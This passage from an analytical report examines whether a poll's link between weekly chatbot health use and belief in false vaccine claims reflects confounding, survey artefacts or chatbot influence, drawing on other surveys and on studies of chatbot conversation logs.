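Even a large adjusted gap could have several explanations. The most alarming is that chatbots mislead people about vaccines. If so, belief in the false claims should rise after people start asking chatbots about health, mostly among those who ask about vaccines, and the gap should be widest on the claims chatbots handle worst. Chatbots would also have to rebut the claim about COVID-19 deaths better than the others, since belief in that claim showed no link to chatbot use. They might, because the claim compares two death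 tolls that are easy to look up. By contrast, a chatbot that searches the web for vaccines and autism may find the CDC's rewritten page, though that page would not help explain the gap on mRNA vaccines and DNA.

The link may instead arise because people who already distrust vaccines or doctors turn to chatbots. Belief would then come before chatbot use, and the gap between users and non-users should shrink when we compare people who trust doctors equally. The poll found no link between chatbot use and belief in the false claim about COVID-19 deaths, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation, that distrust of doctors leads people to chatbots.

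A milder explanation fits better, which is that people who are unsure or worried look things up, whether or not they distrust doctors. A parent with an upcoming MMR appointment during a measles epidemic has good reason to ask whether the vaccine causes autism. Far fewer people face a decision that depends on how many people COVID-19 vaccines killed.

A confounder could also produce the gap, even if chatbot use and belief don't affect each other. Whether we would then expect a gap on the claim about COVID-19 deaths depends on the confounder. We would expect one if the confounder were parenthood, since 35% of parents endorse that claim, compared with 27% of all adults. We would also expect one if it were social media use, which is associated with belief in all four claims.

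The last possibility is that the gap comes partly from how people fill in surveys. Someone who says yes to whatever the questionnaire asks will report using AI every day and also say that false claims are true. This should produce a gap on all four claims, and a similar gap between people who say yes and people who say no to any other activity.

Most of these explanations predict at least some gap on COVID-19 deaths, but the poll could have missed a gap of 5 or 6 points, so the lack of a reported link is evidence only against versions that predict a large gap. It probably counts most against the idea that weekly AI health users are mainly people who have rejected mainstream medicine. The explanations can also be true together, each contributing a few points. A single poll cannot show whether belief or chatbot use came first, which would take repeated interviews with the same people or an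 experiment.

### How much social media use could account for

Social media use is the confounder that can be best estimated from KFF's figures. The table below starts from KFF's figures for the MMR claim, including the 30% that Atta gives for people who use social media for health monthly or occasionally. KFF has not published how many weekly AI health users are also weekly social media users, so the numbers in the two right-hand columns are invented for illustration.

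| Social media use for health | Endorse the MMR claim (KFF) | Share of weekly AI health users (invented) | Share of non-users (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least weekly | 37% | 60% | 15% |
| Monthly or occasionally | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Never | 16% | 10% | 65% |

If AI use made no difference, everyone in a row would be equally likely to endorse the claim. About 33% of weekly AI health users would then endorse it (0.60 × 37 + 0.30 × 30 + 0.10 × 16), compared with about 22% of non-users (0.15 × 37 + 0.20 × 30 + 0.65 × 16). Social media use alone would account for 11 of the 15 points KFF found between the two groups.

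The invented shares are consistent with the poll's totals for each kind of use, but they may not be realistic. KFF describes the two audiences as demographically distinct, with people under 30 and people on lower incomes leaning more towards social media and people aged 30 to 49 leaning more towards AI. This suggests that the audiences overlap less than the invented shares imply. If the shares were 45%, 30% and 25% among weekly AI health users and 20%, 30% and 50% among non-users, social media would account for only about 5 points.

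AI use could also be inflating the gap for social media. With the shares in the table and KFF's figures for AI (35%, 29% and 20%), AI use would account for about 6 of the 21 points between weekly social media users and people who never use it for health. That is less than a third of the gap, whereas social media use would explain most of the AI gap under the same assumptions. KFF could replace this guesswork with a small table showing belief for each combination of AI and social media use.

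The same approach can be applied to the claim that COVID-19 vaccines caused more deaths than the virus did, which 36% of weekly social media users believe, compared with 21% of people who never use social media for health. If about 27% of people in between believe it, the heavier overlap would produce a gap of about 7 points between weekly AI health users and non-users. The poll would miss a true gap of that size nearly half the time. KFF's failure to find a link between AI use and this belief is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that social media explains much of the AI result.

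### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

Some confounders don't appear in the poll at all, such as a liking for alternative medicine or anxiety about health. The E-value, which the statisticians Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, gives a sense of how strong one of them would have to be. It starts from the ratio between the two groups, here 35/20, or 1.75. The formula is

E = ratio + √(ratio × (ratio − 1)) = 1.75 + √(1.75 × 0.75) ≈ 2.9.

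To explain the whole gap, a hidden factor would have to be at least 2.9 times as common among weekly AI health users as among non-users, and people with it would have to be at least 2.9 times as likely to endorse the claim as people without it. If one ratio were below 2.9, the other would have to be above it.

Even ratios of 2.9 on both sides are enough only if every weekly AI health user has the factor. A more realistic example needs somewhat larger ratios. Suppose 60% of weekly users and 20% of non-users are deeply suspicious of official medicine, and that half of suspicious people endorse the MMR claim, against one in eight of everyone else. Then exactly 35% of weekly users and 20% of non-users endorse the claim. In this example, suspicion is three times as common among weekly users as among non-users, and suspicious people are four times as likely as others to endorse the claim.

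KFF measured few gaps as large as this one. People without a trusted provider are about 1.6 times as likely to endorse the MMR claim as people with one, and weekly social media users are about 2.3 times as likely as people who never use it for health. Republicans were about 3.5 times as likely as Democrats in April 2025, but KFF already controls for party. A hidden factor would therefore have to be unusually powerful to explain the entire gap by itself.

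This is less reassuring than it sounds, because several moderate hidden factors could together have the same effect as a single strong one. The E-value should also be calculated from the adjusted ratio, which KFF has not published and which may well be below 1.75. Because of sampling error, the 95% range for the ratio extends down to about 1.4, which gives an E-value of only 2.1. For the other two claims linked to chatbot use, the raw ratios are about 1.5 and the E-values about 2.3. Finally, the E-value concerns only confounders and does not account for the possibility that doubters seek out chatbots or that people's answers are unreliable.

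### Careless and agreeable answers

A few unreliable respondents can badly distort a comparison like this one. Suppose 2% of the sample, about 50 people, say yes to every question. They would make up a tenth of weekly AI health users, because that group is only a fifth of the sample. If 20% of the genuine weekly users endorse the MMR claim, the same rate as non-users, these 50 people would raise the group's figure to 28%. Their answers alone would then account for more than half the reported gap.

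Some people give bogus answers to online polls. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020) compared six sources of survey respondents, with at least 10,000 interviews from each. Three were opt-in panels, which people sign up for themselves, one was a crowdsourcing website, and two were panels that recruit from random samples of home addresses. Some respondents gave answers unrelated to the question, and some gave positive answers regardless of the question. In the opt-in polls, 4% to 7% of respondents gave bogus answers, according to Courthouse News' *Study Finds Online Surveys Vulnerable to Bad Data*. SSRS, which ran the fieldwork for KFF's poll, calls the tendency to answer positively an extreme "positivity bias" in *How Machine Learning and a Parallel Probability Sample Can Help Detect Bad*.

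KFF's poll is much better protected than an opt-in poll because KFF drew its sample at random, so nobody could volunteer for it. Results from Pew Research Center suggest that this matters a great deal. In one test, Pew asked people which of five websites they used at least monthly. Two of the sites, FizzyPress and Doromojo, did not exist. Between 1% and 2% of people in the opt-in panels claimed to use at least one of those two. In the panels recruited by address, the share rounded to zero.

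Random recruitment is KFF's main protection against bogus respondents, and it makes a figure as high as 2% unlikely. KFF's checks for speed and attention are weaker protection, since similar checks missed most of the bogus respondents in the Pew Research Center study. If 0.5% of KFF's sample said yes to everything, they would add about 2 points to the gap.

Ordinary respondents can also lean towards agreement when they have no strong view. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts looked at 60 published articles on what predicts false beliefs and found that researchers often ask whether people agree with a false statement, or whether it is true or false. With such questions, a person who tends to agree will seem to believe many false things.

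KFF reduced this risk by naming all four answers in the question and reversing their order for some people. The risk remains because all four claims are false, so agreeing with any of them counts as believing something false. If KFF had mixed in some true statements about vaccines, it could have checked whether people who endorsed the false claims agreed with everything. The questionnaire also doesn't show that KFF reversed the answers for AI use, which run from "every day" to "never". Someone who always picked the first answer would count as a daily user, and would call a claim "definitely true" whenever that answer came first.

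### Whether "probably true" means belief

The questions probably raised the level of apparent belief, and the lack of a "don't know" option was only one reason. KFF told respondents that the claims were statements "people have made in the media or elsewhere". Every respondent was also given each claim twice in a row, and psychologists have long known that repeating a statement tends to make it seem truer.

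Many people will say they don't know enough to judge a claim if a poll offers that answer. In a survey of parents conducted with *The Washington Post*, KFF (2025) asked whether MMR vaccines can cause autism and included that option. Only 9% of parents said the claim was true, while 48% said they didn't know enough to say. In the May 2026 poll, which didn't offer the option, 36% of parents agreed that MMR vaccines have been *proven* to cause autism. Agreement was four times as high even though the wording was stronger. A change in opinion probably doesn't explain the gap, since the figure for all adults on the May 2026 question had moved by only one point since April 2025.

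Gallup got a similar result in July 2024, when it asked adults whether certain vaccines cause autism and gave them the option of saying they were unsure. Thirteen per cent said yes, 36% said no and 51% were unsure. The technology behind mRNA vaccines is even less familiar. In an earlier KFF poll, 52% said they didn't know enough about it to say whether it was safe.

The word "proven" in the MMR question also makes the answers harder to interpret, because they mix what people think about vaccines with what they think about the state of the evidence. Someone who suspects that the MMR vaccine causes autism but knows that nobody has proved it should, strictly, answer "false". Someone who has only heard that scientists disagree might overlook the word and answer "probably true". The CDC's rewritten page probably made this confusion more common. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the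 Public’s Uncertainty on Vaccines* (2025) warned of this the day after the change.

These problems affect the 35% and the 20% more than they affect the gap between them. Weekly AI health users and non-users answered the same questions, so guessing would not create a gap if it were equally common in both groups. It could create one if weekly users had fewer settled views, and more of them are in the mixed middle, which suggests that this is partly true. But guessing is unlikely to account for all 15 points. If guessers choose "true" half the time and everyone else does so a tenth of the time, the share of guessers would have to be nearly 40 points higher among weekly users than among non-users to produce the whole gap.

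Confident answers are not always reliable either. In *Measuring Misperceptions?*, Graham (2023) shows that even people who report complete certainty in a falsehood, including falsehoods about vaccine side effects and the COVID-19 death toll, often give a different answer when asked again. So some of the 8% of adults who told KFF that COVID-19 vaccines have definitely killed more people than the virus might not say so a month later. If people in both groups change their answers at random, the true gap between the groups would be wider than the one KFF measured.

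## Other surveys and the trend over time

Other surveys can help show whether people who ask chatbots about health have turned away from medicine or just want a quick answer. In an earlier KFF poll of 1,343 adults, conducted between 24 February and 2 March 2026, 32% had asked a chatbot about health in the past year, including 29% who asked about physical health and 16% about mental health. Far more had consulted a health professional (80%) or a search engine (68%).

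### Who asks

Young adults are the most likely to ask chatbots about health. In the March report, 36% of people under 30 had asked about physical health, and 28% had asked about mental health, compared with 8% of people aged 50 and over. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to ask about mental health (30% v. 14%), and Black and Hispanic adults were more likely to do so than white adults. But KFF found no difference by ethnicity or insurance for physical health, which would normally include questions about vaccines.

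The May poll found similar results. In its 17 June report, KFF put monthly use at about three in ten in every income and education group, although the report's summary describes AI use as more common among richer and better-educated people. Pew Research Center found much larger differences by income and education in a late June survey of 3,488 adults (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). Overall, 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. The share was 44% among college graduates and 23% among people with no more than a high school education, and 48% among upper-income adults and 28% among lower-income adults.

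These results are hard to reconcile. In KFF's poll, about 30% of the least educated adults ask a chatbot about health every month, while in Pew's survey only 23% of them ever do. The difference may come from the wording. Pew Research Center (2026) first asked whether people ever use a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and put the health questions only to the 51% who said yes. KFF asked everyone about "AI tools or chatbots", and people could reasonably count reading the AI summary above their search results as using one.

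Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* gives the results of an October 2025 Pew survey of 5,111 adults. HealthDay (2026) covers a survey of more than 5,500 adults by Gallup and West Health, a non-profit that works on healthcare costs. Burke-Garcia (2025) describes a survey by the research organisation NORC.

| Survey | Date | What counted as using AI for health | Share of adults |
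|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | October 2025 | At least sometimes | 22% |
| West Health-Gallup | October to December 2025 | Any use for physical or mental health information | About 25% |
| NORC | Published November 2025 | Any use for health information | About 25% |
| KFF | February to March 2026 | In the past year | 32% |
| KFF | May 2026 | At least monthly | 29% |
| KFF | May 2026 | At least occasionally | 59% |
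| Pew | June 2026 | For any of eight reasons | 34% |

KFF's 59% is much higher than the other figures. Use can't have nearly doubled between early March and May, so many people who told KFF they ask AI "occasionally" probably do so very rarely. Pew's October survey shows a similar pattern. In that survey, 22% said "at least sometimes" and 59% said "never", according to EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice*, which leaves nearly a fifth of adults who barely use chatbots for health but wouldn't say "never".

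KFF's non-users are the 41% who chose "never" when a less absolute answer was available, so they are a narrower group than the non-users in most other surveys. They may include many people who actively avoid AI. Kikuchi and colleagues found that only 21% of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI use chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who are more excited. This makes it more likely that part of the gap between users and non-users on MMR and autism comes from something unusual about people who refuse to use AI.

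### Why they ask

In KFF's March report, people who had used AI for health most often did so for speed, with 65% saying that wanting quick or immediate information was a major reason. Forty-one per cent wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 36% felt more comfortable looking things up privately. Nineteen per cent said they couldn't afford a provider, and 18% had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment.

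Among users under 30, 38% said a major reason they used chatbots for health information was that they didn't have a provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. A third of users with household incomes below $40,000 said they couldn't afford a visit.

The Gallup survey asked about a longer list of reasons. West Health reports that 71% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days wanted answers quickly, and 67% were curious about what answer the AI would give. 59% liked to do their own research before seeing a doctor, and 56% liked to do it afterwards. PBS reports that roughly two in ten had felt ignored or dismissed by a provider, which is the listed reason closest to medical mistrust.

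Two in ten is too few to explain KFF's result. Suppose a fifth of weekly AI health users turned to chatbots because a doctor had dismissed them, and the rest endorsed the MMR claim at the same 20% rate as non-users. Then 95% of the dismissed users would have to endorse it for the whole group to reach 35% (0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 20 = 35). No group that KFF has described has a rate close to that, including parents who skip vaccines. Poor access doesn't explain the result either. If 18% of weekly users lack a provider and endorse the claim at the 39% rate KFF found among people without a trusted one, they would raise the group's rate by only about 3 points.

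This argument has two weaknesses. People who ask every week may have stronger grievances than people who asked once last month, and a person can distrust doctors without giving that as a reason for opening ChatGPT. Still, mistrust would have to be far more common among weekly users than among AI health users in general to explain most of the gap.

Fifty-eight per cent of people who had asked AI about physical health told KFF that they later followed up with a provider, as did 42% of those who had asked about mental health. The rest aren't necessarily avoiding doctors, since many questions don't need one. Among all adults under 30, 21% had asked AI about physical health and then not seen anyone about it, around twice the share among older adults. People who don't follow up won't hear a doctor's correction if the chatbot got something wrong.

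### How social media users differ

Poorer adults are more likely to use social media for health information. KFF found that 40% of those with household incomes of $40,000 or less do so at least monthly, compared with 31% of all adults. The share is also higher among Hispanic adults (42%), adults under 30 (40%) and Black adults (39%). Social media users are about as likely as AI users to cite access as a major reason, but the share is 25% among those with low incomes and 6% among those earning $90,000 or more.

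People also want different things from social media and chatbots. Many social media users want to learn from others with the same condition, and someone who joins a group for parents of autistic children may see the MMR claim there without ever asking about vaccines. Chatbot users usually have to raise the subject themselves.

Income and education are therefore more likely to explain the social media gap than the AI gap. Adults without a degree endorse the vaccine claims more often, and they are overrepresented among people who get health information from social media but not among AI users. If Pew is right, they are heavily underrepresented among AI users. Youth, ethnicity and the overlap between the two audiences could still explain the AI gap.

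### Trust and confidence

A chatbot can only change people's minds if they believe it. In KFF's March report, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. In Gallup's survey, only about a third of recent users trusted the accuracy of AI health information, while 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither, according to The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026). Gallup's middle option probably explains much of the difference, because people with mild trust can choose it instead of "a fair amount".

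Presiado, Montero and colleagues (2024) found in *KFF Health Misinformation Tracking Poll* that 29% of all adults trusted chatbots to provide reliable health information in June 2024. KFF's March 2026 figures imply that this rose only slightly, to about 33% (0.29 × 69 + 0.71 × 18). Monthly use of AI for health grew much more, from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026. This suggests that many of the new users already trusted AI, rather than coming to trust it through use, although the two polls may also differ for other reasons.

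Adults' confidence in their ability to judge information from chatbots has grown more than their trust in it. In 2024, 42% were confident that they could tell what was true from what was false. In May 2026, when KFF asked specifically about health information, 56% were confident. That share was 69% among people who use AI for health at least monthly and 51% among everyone else.

Neither question tested whether people can tell true information from false. A British poll for the Academy of Medical Sciences found that 49% of people aged 16 to 24 say they find misleading health information easy to spot, compared with 31% of people aged 75 and over. In the United States, adults aged 30 to 49 endorse the false vaccine claims more often than older adults, so confidence does not reliably show who is right.

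High trust among users makes it plausible that chatbots affect vaccine beliefs, but the effect could go in either direction. A trusted chatbot that says the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism should reduce belief that it does.

### A survey in 13 countries

Most of these surveys describe chatbot users but don't relate chatbot use to beliefs about vaccines. The closest parallel to KFF's result comes from the communications firm Edelman (2026), which surveyed 16,009 people online in 16 countries in February and March. In 13 of the countries, it asked whether six health claims were true and offered "I don't know" as an answer. The two claims about vaccines were that the risks of childhood vaccination outweigh the benefits and that vaccines are used for population control. In the United States, 26% said the first was true and 19% said the second was.

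Edelman then divided people by how many of the six claims they believed. Across the 13 countries, 29% believed none, 41% believed one or two, and 30% believed three or more. The table shows the percentage of each group who have let a source influence their health decisions.

| Source | No claims | One or two claims | Three or more claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| My doctor | 80 | 84 | 80 |
| Medical scientists and experts | 63 | 68 | 71 |
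| Friends and family | 51 | 60 | 71 |
| Government health officials | 37 | 40 | 54 |
| Online creators with medical training | 19 | 28 | 53 |
| Online creators without medical training | 9 | 17 | 45 |
| AI platforms | 13 | 25 | 46 |

KFF reports the share of AI users who hold a belief. Edelman reports the reverse, the share of believers who use AI, but its figures can be converted for comparison. About 28% of all respondents have let AI influence a health decision (0.29 × 13 + 0.41 × 25 + 0.30 × 46), and half of them believe three or more of the claims, compared with 22% of everyone else. As in KFF's poll, belief is more common among AI users, but the gap is wider.

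But belief is associated with using almost every source in the table, including government officials and medical scientists. Edelman also found that people who believe three or more claims are more than twice as likely as those who believe none to read traditional health news at least monthly. If AI were an especially bad influence, we would expect it to stand out from sources that give mostly sound information, but its figures look much like those for creators with medical training. The pattern fits better with some people consuming a lot of health information of every kind and picking up dubious claims in the process, or with worried people looking everywhere for information.

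The pattern could also come partly from people who say yes to everything. Edelman filled quotas for age, gender and region in an online survey, which gives less protection against such respondents than KFF's random sample of addresses. The flat figures for doctors suggest that this isn't the full explanation, since these respondents would have raised those figures too. But 80% were already saying yes for doctors, so the figures had little room to rise.

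The pooled figures also obscure differences between countries. In India, 54% said the risks of childhood vaccination outweigh the benefits, compared with 19% in Japan. Confidence in AI is also unusually high in India, where 81% think a layperson who knows how to use it can do at least one medical task as well as a professional, compared with 53% of Americans. Combining a country where vaccine doubt and confidence in AI are both common with countries where both are rarer can produce a link between them even if there is none within any country. Age could also produce a link, because 40% of people under 35 believe three or more claims, compared with 17% of people aged 55 and over. Edelman's percentages are not adjusted for country or age.

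A person could also believe four of the six claims without doubting vaccines. One, for example, is that animal protein is healthier than plant protein. Edelman itself calls the claims "divisive" rather than false. Its survey therefore supports a link between AI use and unorthodox health beliefs in general, and only indirectly the link KFF found.

In a Fortune commentary, Edelman (2026) argues that doubts about vaccination do not come from distrust of doctors. The survey gives this some support, since 78% of people who believe three or more claims trust their doctor to tell the truth about health, compared with 79% of those who believe none. Yet around six in ten of the first group had disregarded a provider's guidance in the past year in favour of friends, family or social media, so many of them evidently trust their doctor but don't always follow medical advice.

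The Canadian Medical Association commissioned a survey that asked people to explain their own doubts. The pollster Abacus Data questioned 5,000 Canadians online from 3 to 13 November 2025, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026). Ritchie (2026) reports that half said misinformation had made them sceptical of advice from healthcare providers. People are not very good at telling where their opinions came from, and someone who believes a false claim wouldn't call it misinformation. The answer also covers misinformation from any source, so it is weak evidence of what chatbots contribute.

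### Which came first

Surveys that cover several years tend to question new people each time. For example, *Trends in Perception of Generative AI in Healthcare by US Adult Demographics* (Rader, Gertz and colleagues, 2026) used separate samples of about 3,100 adults in May 2023 and November 2025. Such surveys can't show whether a given person began to doubt vaccines before or after starting to use a chatbot.

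A survey that returned to the same people could test whether using chatbots leads people to believe the MMR claim. Researchers would start with adults who reject the claim and don't use AI for health, then compare those who had become weekly users a year later with those who had not. If chatbots spread the claim, a larger share of the new users than of the others should have come to endorse it. Researchers could also check whether people who endorsed the claim at the start were more likely to take up chatbots.

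A study of feasible size could detect an effect near KFF's 15-point gap, though not one of 2 or 3 points. If 5,000 people took part and 10% became weekly users, about 370 of the new users would have rejected the claim at the start. If one in ten of those 370 changed their minds, the margin of error on that share would be around 4 points, assuming a design effect of 2. Because many people answer the same question differently from one month to the next, researchers should ask about beliefs more than once before measuring any change. Pew already uses the same panel of Americans for many of its surveys, so it could do this without recruiting anyone new.

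### Use and belief since 2023

KFF's own polls allow a cruder test. If chatbots were causing people to believe false claims about vaccines, belief in those claims should have risen as chatbot use spread. The table uses KFF's published trends to show the percentage of all adults who use AI for health at least weekly and the percentage who endorse each claim.

| | June 2023 | 2024 | January 2025 | April 2025 | May 2026 |
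|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly AI use for health | not asked | 13 (June) | not asked | not asked | 20 |
| MMR vaccines are proven to cause autism | 24 | not asked | 24 | 25 | 26 |
| Measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles | not asked | 19 (March) | not asked | 19 | 17 |
| mRNA vaccines can change DNA | not asked | not asked | not asked | 30 | 24 |
| COVID-19 vaccines killed more people than the virus | 20 | not asked | 26 | not asked | 27 |

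Belief in the MMR claim barely moved. To see whether that counts against chatbots, we need to know how much it should have moved if they were to blame. Between June 2024 and May 2026, the share of adults using AI for health at least weekly rose by 7 points. The share using it monthly or occasionally rose by 17 points, from 23% to 40%. Suppose the entire gap in KFF's poll were an effect of chatbots, so that weekly use raised a person's chance of endorsing the claim by 15 points and lighter use raised it by 9. National belief would then have gone up by

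0.07 × 15 + 0.17 × 9 ≈ 2.6 points.

The margin of error on a change between two KFF polls is about 4 points, so KFF could easily miss a rise of 2.6 points, and the 2-point rise it recorded could easily be chance. KFF would need to interview nearly 9,000 people in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small. We would therefore expect a nearly flat trend whether chatbots caused the whole gap or none of it.

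The test is slightly stronger if it starts in June 2023. If almost nobody was asking chatbots about health then, the predicted rise by May 2026 is 6.6 points by the same calculation, slightly too large to fit the data. But ChatGPT had already been available for more than six months, and KFF did not measure health use that year. If use in June 2023 was half what it was a year later, the predicted rise falls to 4.6 points, which is within the margin. The trend therefore counts, at most, against the most extreme version of the idea, in which chatbots account for the whole gap and nearly all of their influence came after June 2023.

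The measles epidemic and the CDC's new page on autism could also each have moved national belief by a few points, and that change could have hidden an effect or been mistaken for one.

The trends for the other claims show how much belief can change for reasons like these. Endorsement of the mRNA claim fell by 6 points in 13 months, a drop too large to attribute to sampling error, even though weekly AI health users are more likely than non-users to endorse it. The share of adults who had heard the claim also fell, from 45% to 36%, so it may have been circulating less. Chatbots could still have persuaded some people, but whatever reduced belief had a larger effect.

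Hearing a claim doesn't always lead to believing it. Between March 2024 and April 2025, as measles spread and Kennedy took office, the share of adults who had heard that the measles vaccine is more dangerous than the disease rose from 18% to 33%. The share who endorsed the claim stayed at 19%, and the share who called it definitely false rose from 38% to 43%.

Endorsement rose most for the claim that COVID-19 vaccines killed more people than the virus. Six of the seven points came before January 2025, but the share of adults who call the claim definitely false has kept falling, from 47% in June 2023 to 43% in January 2025 and 39% in May 2026. This is the only claim for which KFF reports no link with AI use, although national trends alone would make it seem the most likely to have spread through chatbots.

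## Records of what people really ask chatbots about health

Surveys rely on people to remember and describe their own chatbot use. Records of real conversations avoid that problem, and could show how many people who ask chatbots about health ever ask about vaccines. None of the main studies counts vaccine questions, but some give enough detail to suggest that such questions are rare.

### How much chatbot use is about health

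According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about healthcare, and one in four of the chatbot's 800 million regular users asks about it in a given week. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, doesn't explain how it identified these messages, so outsiders can't check the figures. The document also promotes ChatGPT and the company's policy ideas.

An earlier study by OpenAI and academic economists, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), gives much more information about its methods. It sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and mid-2025. A language model read each message, along with up to ten earlier ones, and put it in one of 24 categories. No researcher saw the messages, but the team compared the model's choices with human ones on a set of public chats. The sample leaves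 out deleted conversations and users who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. People who distrust large institutions may be more likely to refuse, so the sample could miss some vaccine sceptics.

One of the 24 categories covers health, fitness, beauty and self-care, which the team treated as a kind of personal advice. The team put factual questions with the same answer for everyone under "seeking information", so a question such as "Does the MMR vaccine cause autism?" could easily have gone there without being marked as a health question.

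The panel in Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* is the closest match to the people KFF polled. It consists of Americans who volunteered to share their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The researchers analysed 3.4 million conversations from 65,689 adults and used a language model to choose each conversation's main subject from a list of 28. Health and medicine was the most common, at 10.2% of conversations. A classifier that checked every conversation for health, including emotional support, found it in 22%. Among panel members, 49% had at least one conversation with health as a main or secondary subject.

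Health makes up a similar share of other collections of ChatGPT histories. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), by Karnam and colleagues, health was the largest topic, at 10.1%, and mental health added 5.7%. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete histories, and 7.7% of the 202,590 conversations were about health.

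The Rutgers records suggest that people ask about health less often than they tell pollsters. Panel members averaged about 52 conversations in the year, of which about 11 concerned health on the wider definition. In KFF's poll, 20% of all adults said they ask AI about health at least weekly. About half of adults use chatbots, so that is roughly 40% of chatbot users. Their weekly questions alone should bring the average among users to about 21 health conversations a year (0.4 × 52 weeks). Part of the difference may come from people who use other chatbots or return to the same conversation for months. Some of KFF's respondents probably also counted AI summaries in search results or overestimated how often they ask.

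### What people ask

The most detailed breakdown comes from *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), which analysed a random sample of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026. About 22% were from the United States, and the sample excluded business and school accounts. Software removed identifying details, a language model wrote a short summary of each conversation, and another step sorted the conversations by purpose. Clinicians checked a sample of the labels and agreed with the software, though the paper doesn't say how often.

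| Purpose of the conversation | Share of Copilot health conversations |
|---|---|
| General health information | 40.7% |
| Research and academic work | 11.6% |
| Symptoms and health concerns | 10.9% |
| Medical paperwork | 9.8% |
| Fitness and lifestyle | 9.0% |
| Conditions and ongoing care | 8.0% |
| Emotional wellbeing | 3.9% |
| Finding and arranging care | 3.1% |
| Insurance and costs | 2.7% |
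| Health devices and apps | 0.4% |

About a fifth of these conversations were for study or paperwork, so a frequent user could be a nursing student rather than someone looking for a substitute for a doctor. Rutgers University found a different mix on ChatGPT, where emotional support made up 20% of health conversations and questions about symptoms or conditions made up about a quarter.

In the Copilot data, one in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned someone other than the user, such as a child, a partner or an ageing parent. Infant and child health made up 6.8% of all symptom conversations, or about 0.7% of all health conversations. Some parents' questions, including many about vaccines, will be counted under general information instead.

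OpenAI reports that seven in ten American health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. But 15 of the 24 hours in a day, or 63%, fall outside that window. The timing is equally consistent with people being unable to get to a doctor and with people looking things up when they have a free moment. 28% of US adults told Kikuchi and colleagues that getting health information quickly was a reason they used chatbots.

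### How rare vaccine questions may be

Costa-Gomes and colleagues list the five most common topics for each of six purposes, and vaccines are not among the 30. The fifth topic under general information made up 6.5% of that group, so a separate vaccine topic there would have been less than about 2.6% of all health conversations (0.407 × 6.5). The total share of vaccine questions could be higher, because they could be scattered among broader topics such as how treatments work or how to prevent illness.

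*What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) introduces HealthChat-11K, a dataset of health conversations taken from two public collections of about a million chats each, WildChat-1M and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Most of the chats in these collections date from 2023 and 2024, and users knew that researchers might publish them, which could have discouraged sensitive questions. The team used a language model and some manual checks to remove non-English chats, school essays, fiction and other unsuitable material. This left 11,000 conversations containing 25,000 user messages.

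The language model then labelled each message by what the user wanted, such as a diagnosis or a treatment. About 10% of the dataset fell into a category for other health requests. The team read a random sample of 100 of these and described five recurring themes, including whether vaccines and masks are necessary or harmful. They didn't count how often that theme came up. If it made up as much as a fifth of the category, vaccines and masks together would account for about 2% of the dataset.

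One per cent is therefore a reasonable guess for the share of health conversations that are about vaccines, though the true figure could be several times higher or lower. The measles epidemic may have raised it in the United States since then. For different shares, the table shows the chance that someone who has one health conversation a week for a year would ask about vaccines at least once, if vaccine questions came up at random. If a fraction v of conversations concern vaccines, this chance is 1 − (1 − v)⁵². The last column divides KFF's 15-point gap on MMR and autism by this chance. The result is how much belief would have to rise among people who asked for chatbots' answers to explain the whole gap.

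| Share of health conversations about vaccines | Users who ask at least once in a year | Rise in belief needed among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | impossible |
| 0.5% | 23% | 65 points |
| 1% | 41% | 37 points |
| 2% | 65% | 23 points |

The first row is impossible because 20% of non-users already endorse the claim, so a chatbot that convinced everyone who asked could raise belief by at most 80 points. At 1%, most users would never have asked about vaccines, and chatbots would have had to convert more than a third of those who did.

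The middle column is probably too high because it assumes that questions come up at random. If health conversations were spread evenly across the Rutgers panel, nearly everyone would have had one, but only 49% did. Some people use chatbots far more than others, and people return to the subjects that interest them. If this unevenness halved the 41% in the table, only a fifth of users would have asked about vaccines, and belief among them would have to rise by about 74 points. On the other hand, about a third of KFF's weekly AI health users say they ask every day, and many have used chatbots for more than a year, so they have had more chances to ask.

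These figures make it less likely that chatbots' answers to questions about vaccines explain most of the gap, though they could still have caused a few points of it. Chatbots could also have an effect when users don't ask about vaccines, for example if a parent asks what causes autism and the chatbot brings up MMR.

### Leading questions

A leading question contains an assumption. "Which vaccine ingredient causes autism?" assumes that one of them does, so a chatbot that simply names an ingredient affirms the false claim. "Does the MMR vaccine cause autism?" mentions the same claim but can be answered "no".

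Paruchuri and colleagues measured how often people ask leading questions about treatments. They counted a question as leading if the user suggested a particular treatment, such as by asking whether a certain drug would work for their condition instead of asking which drug would be best. About 23% of messages asking for treatment recommendations were leading, and about 33% of conversations that included such a request had at least one leading message. A language model classified the messages, and a person who checked 100 of its classifications agreed with 88.

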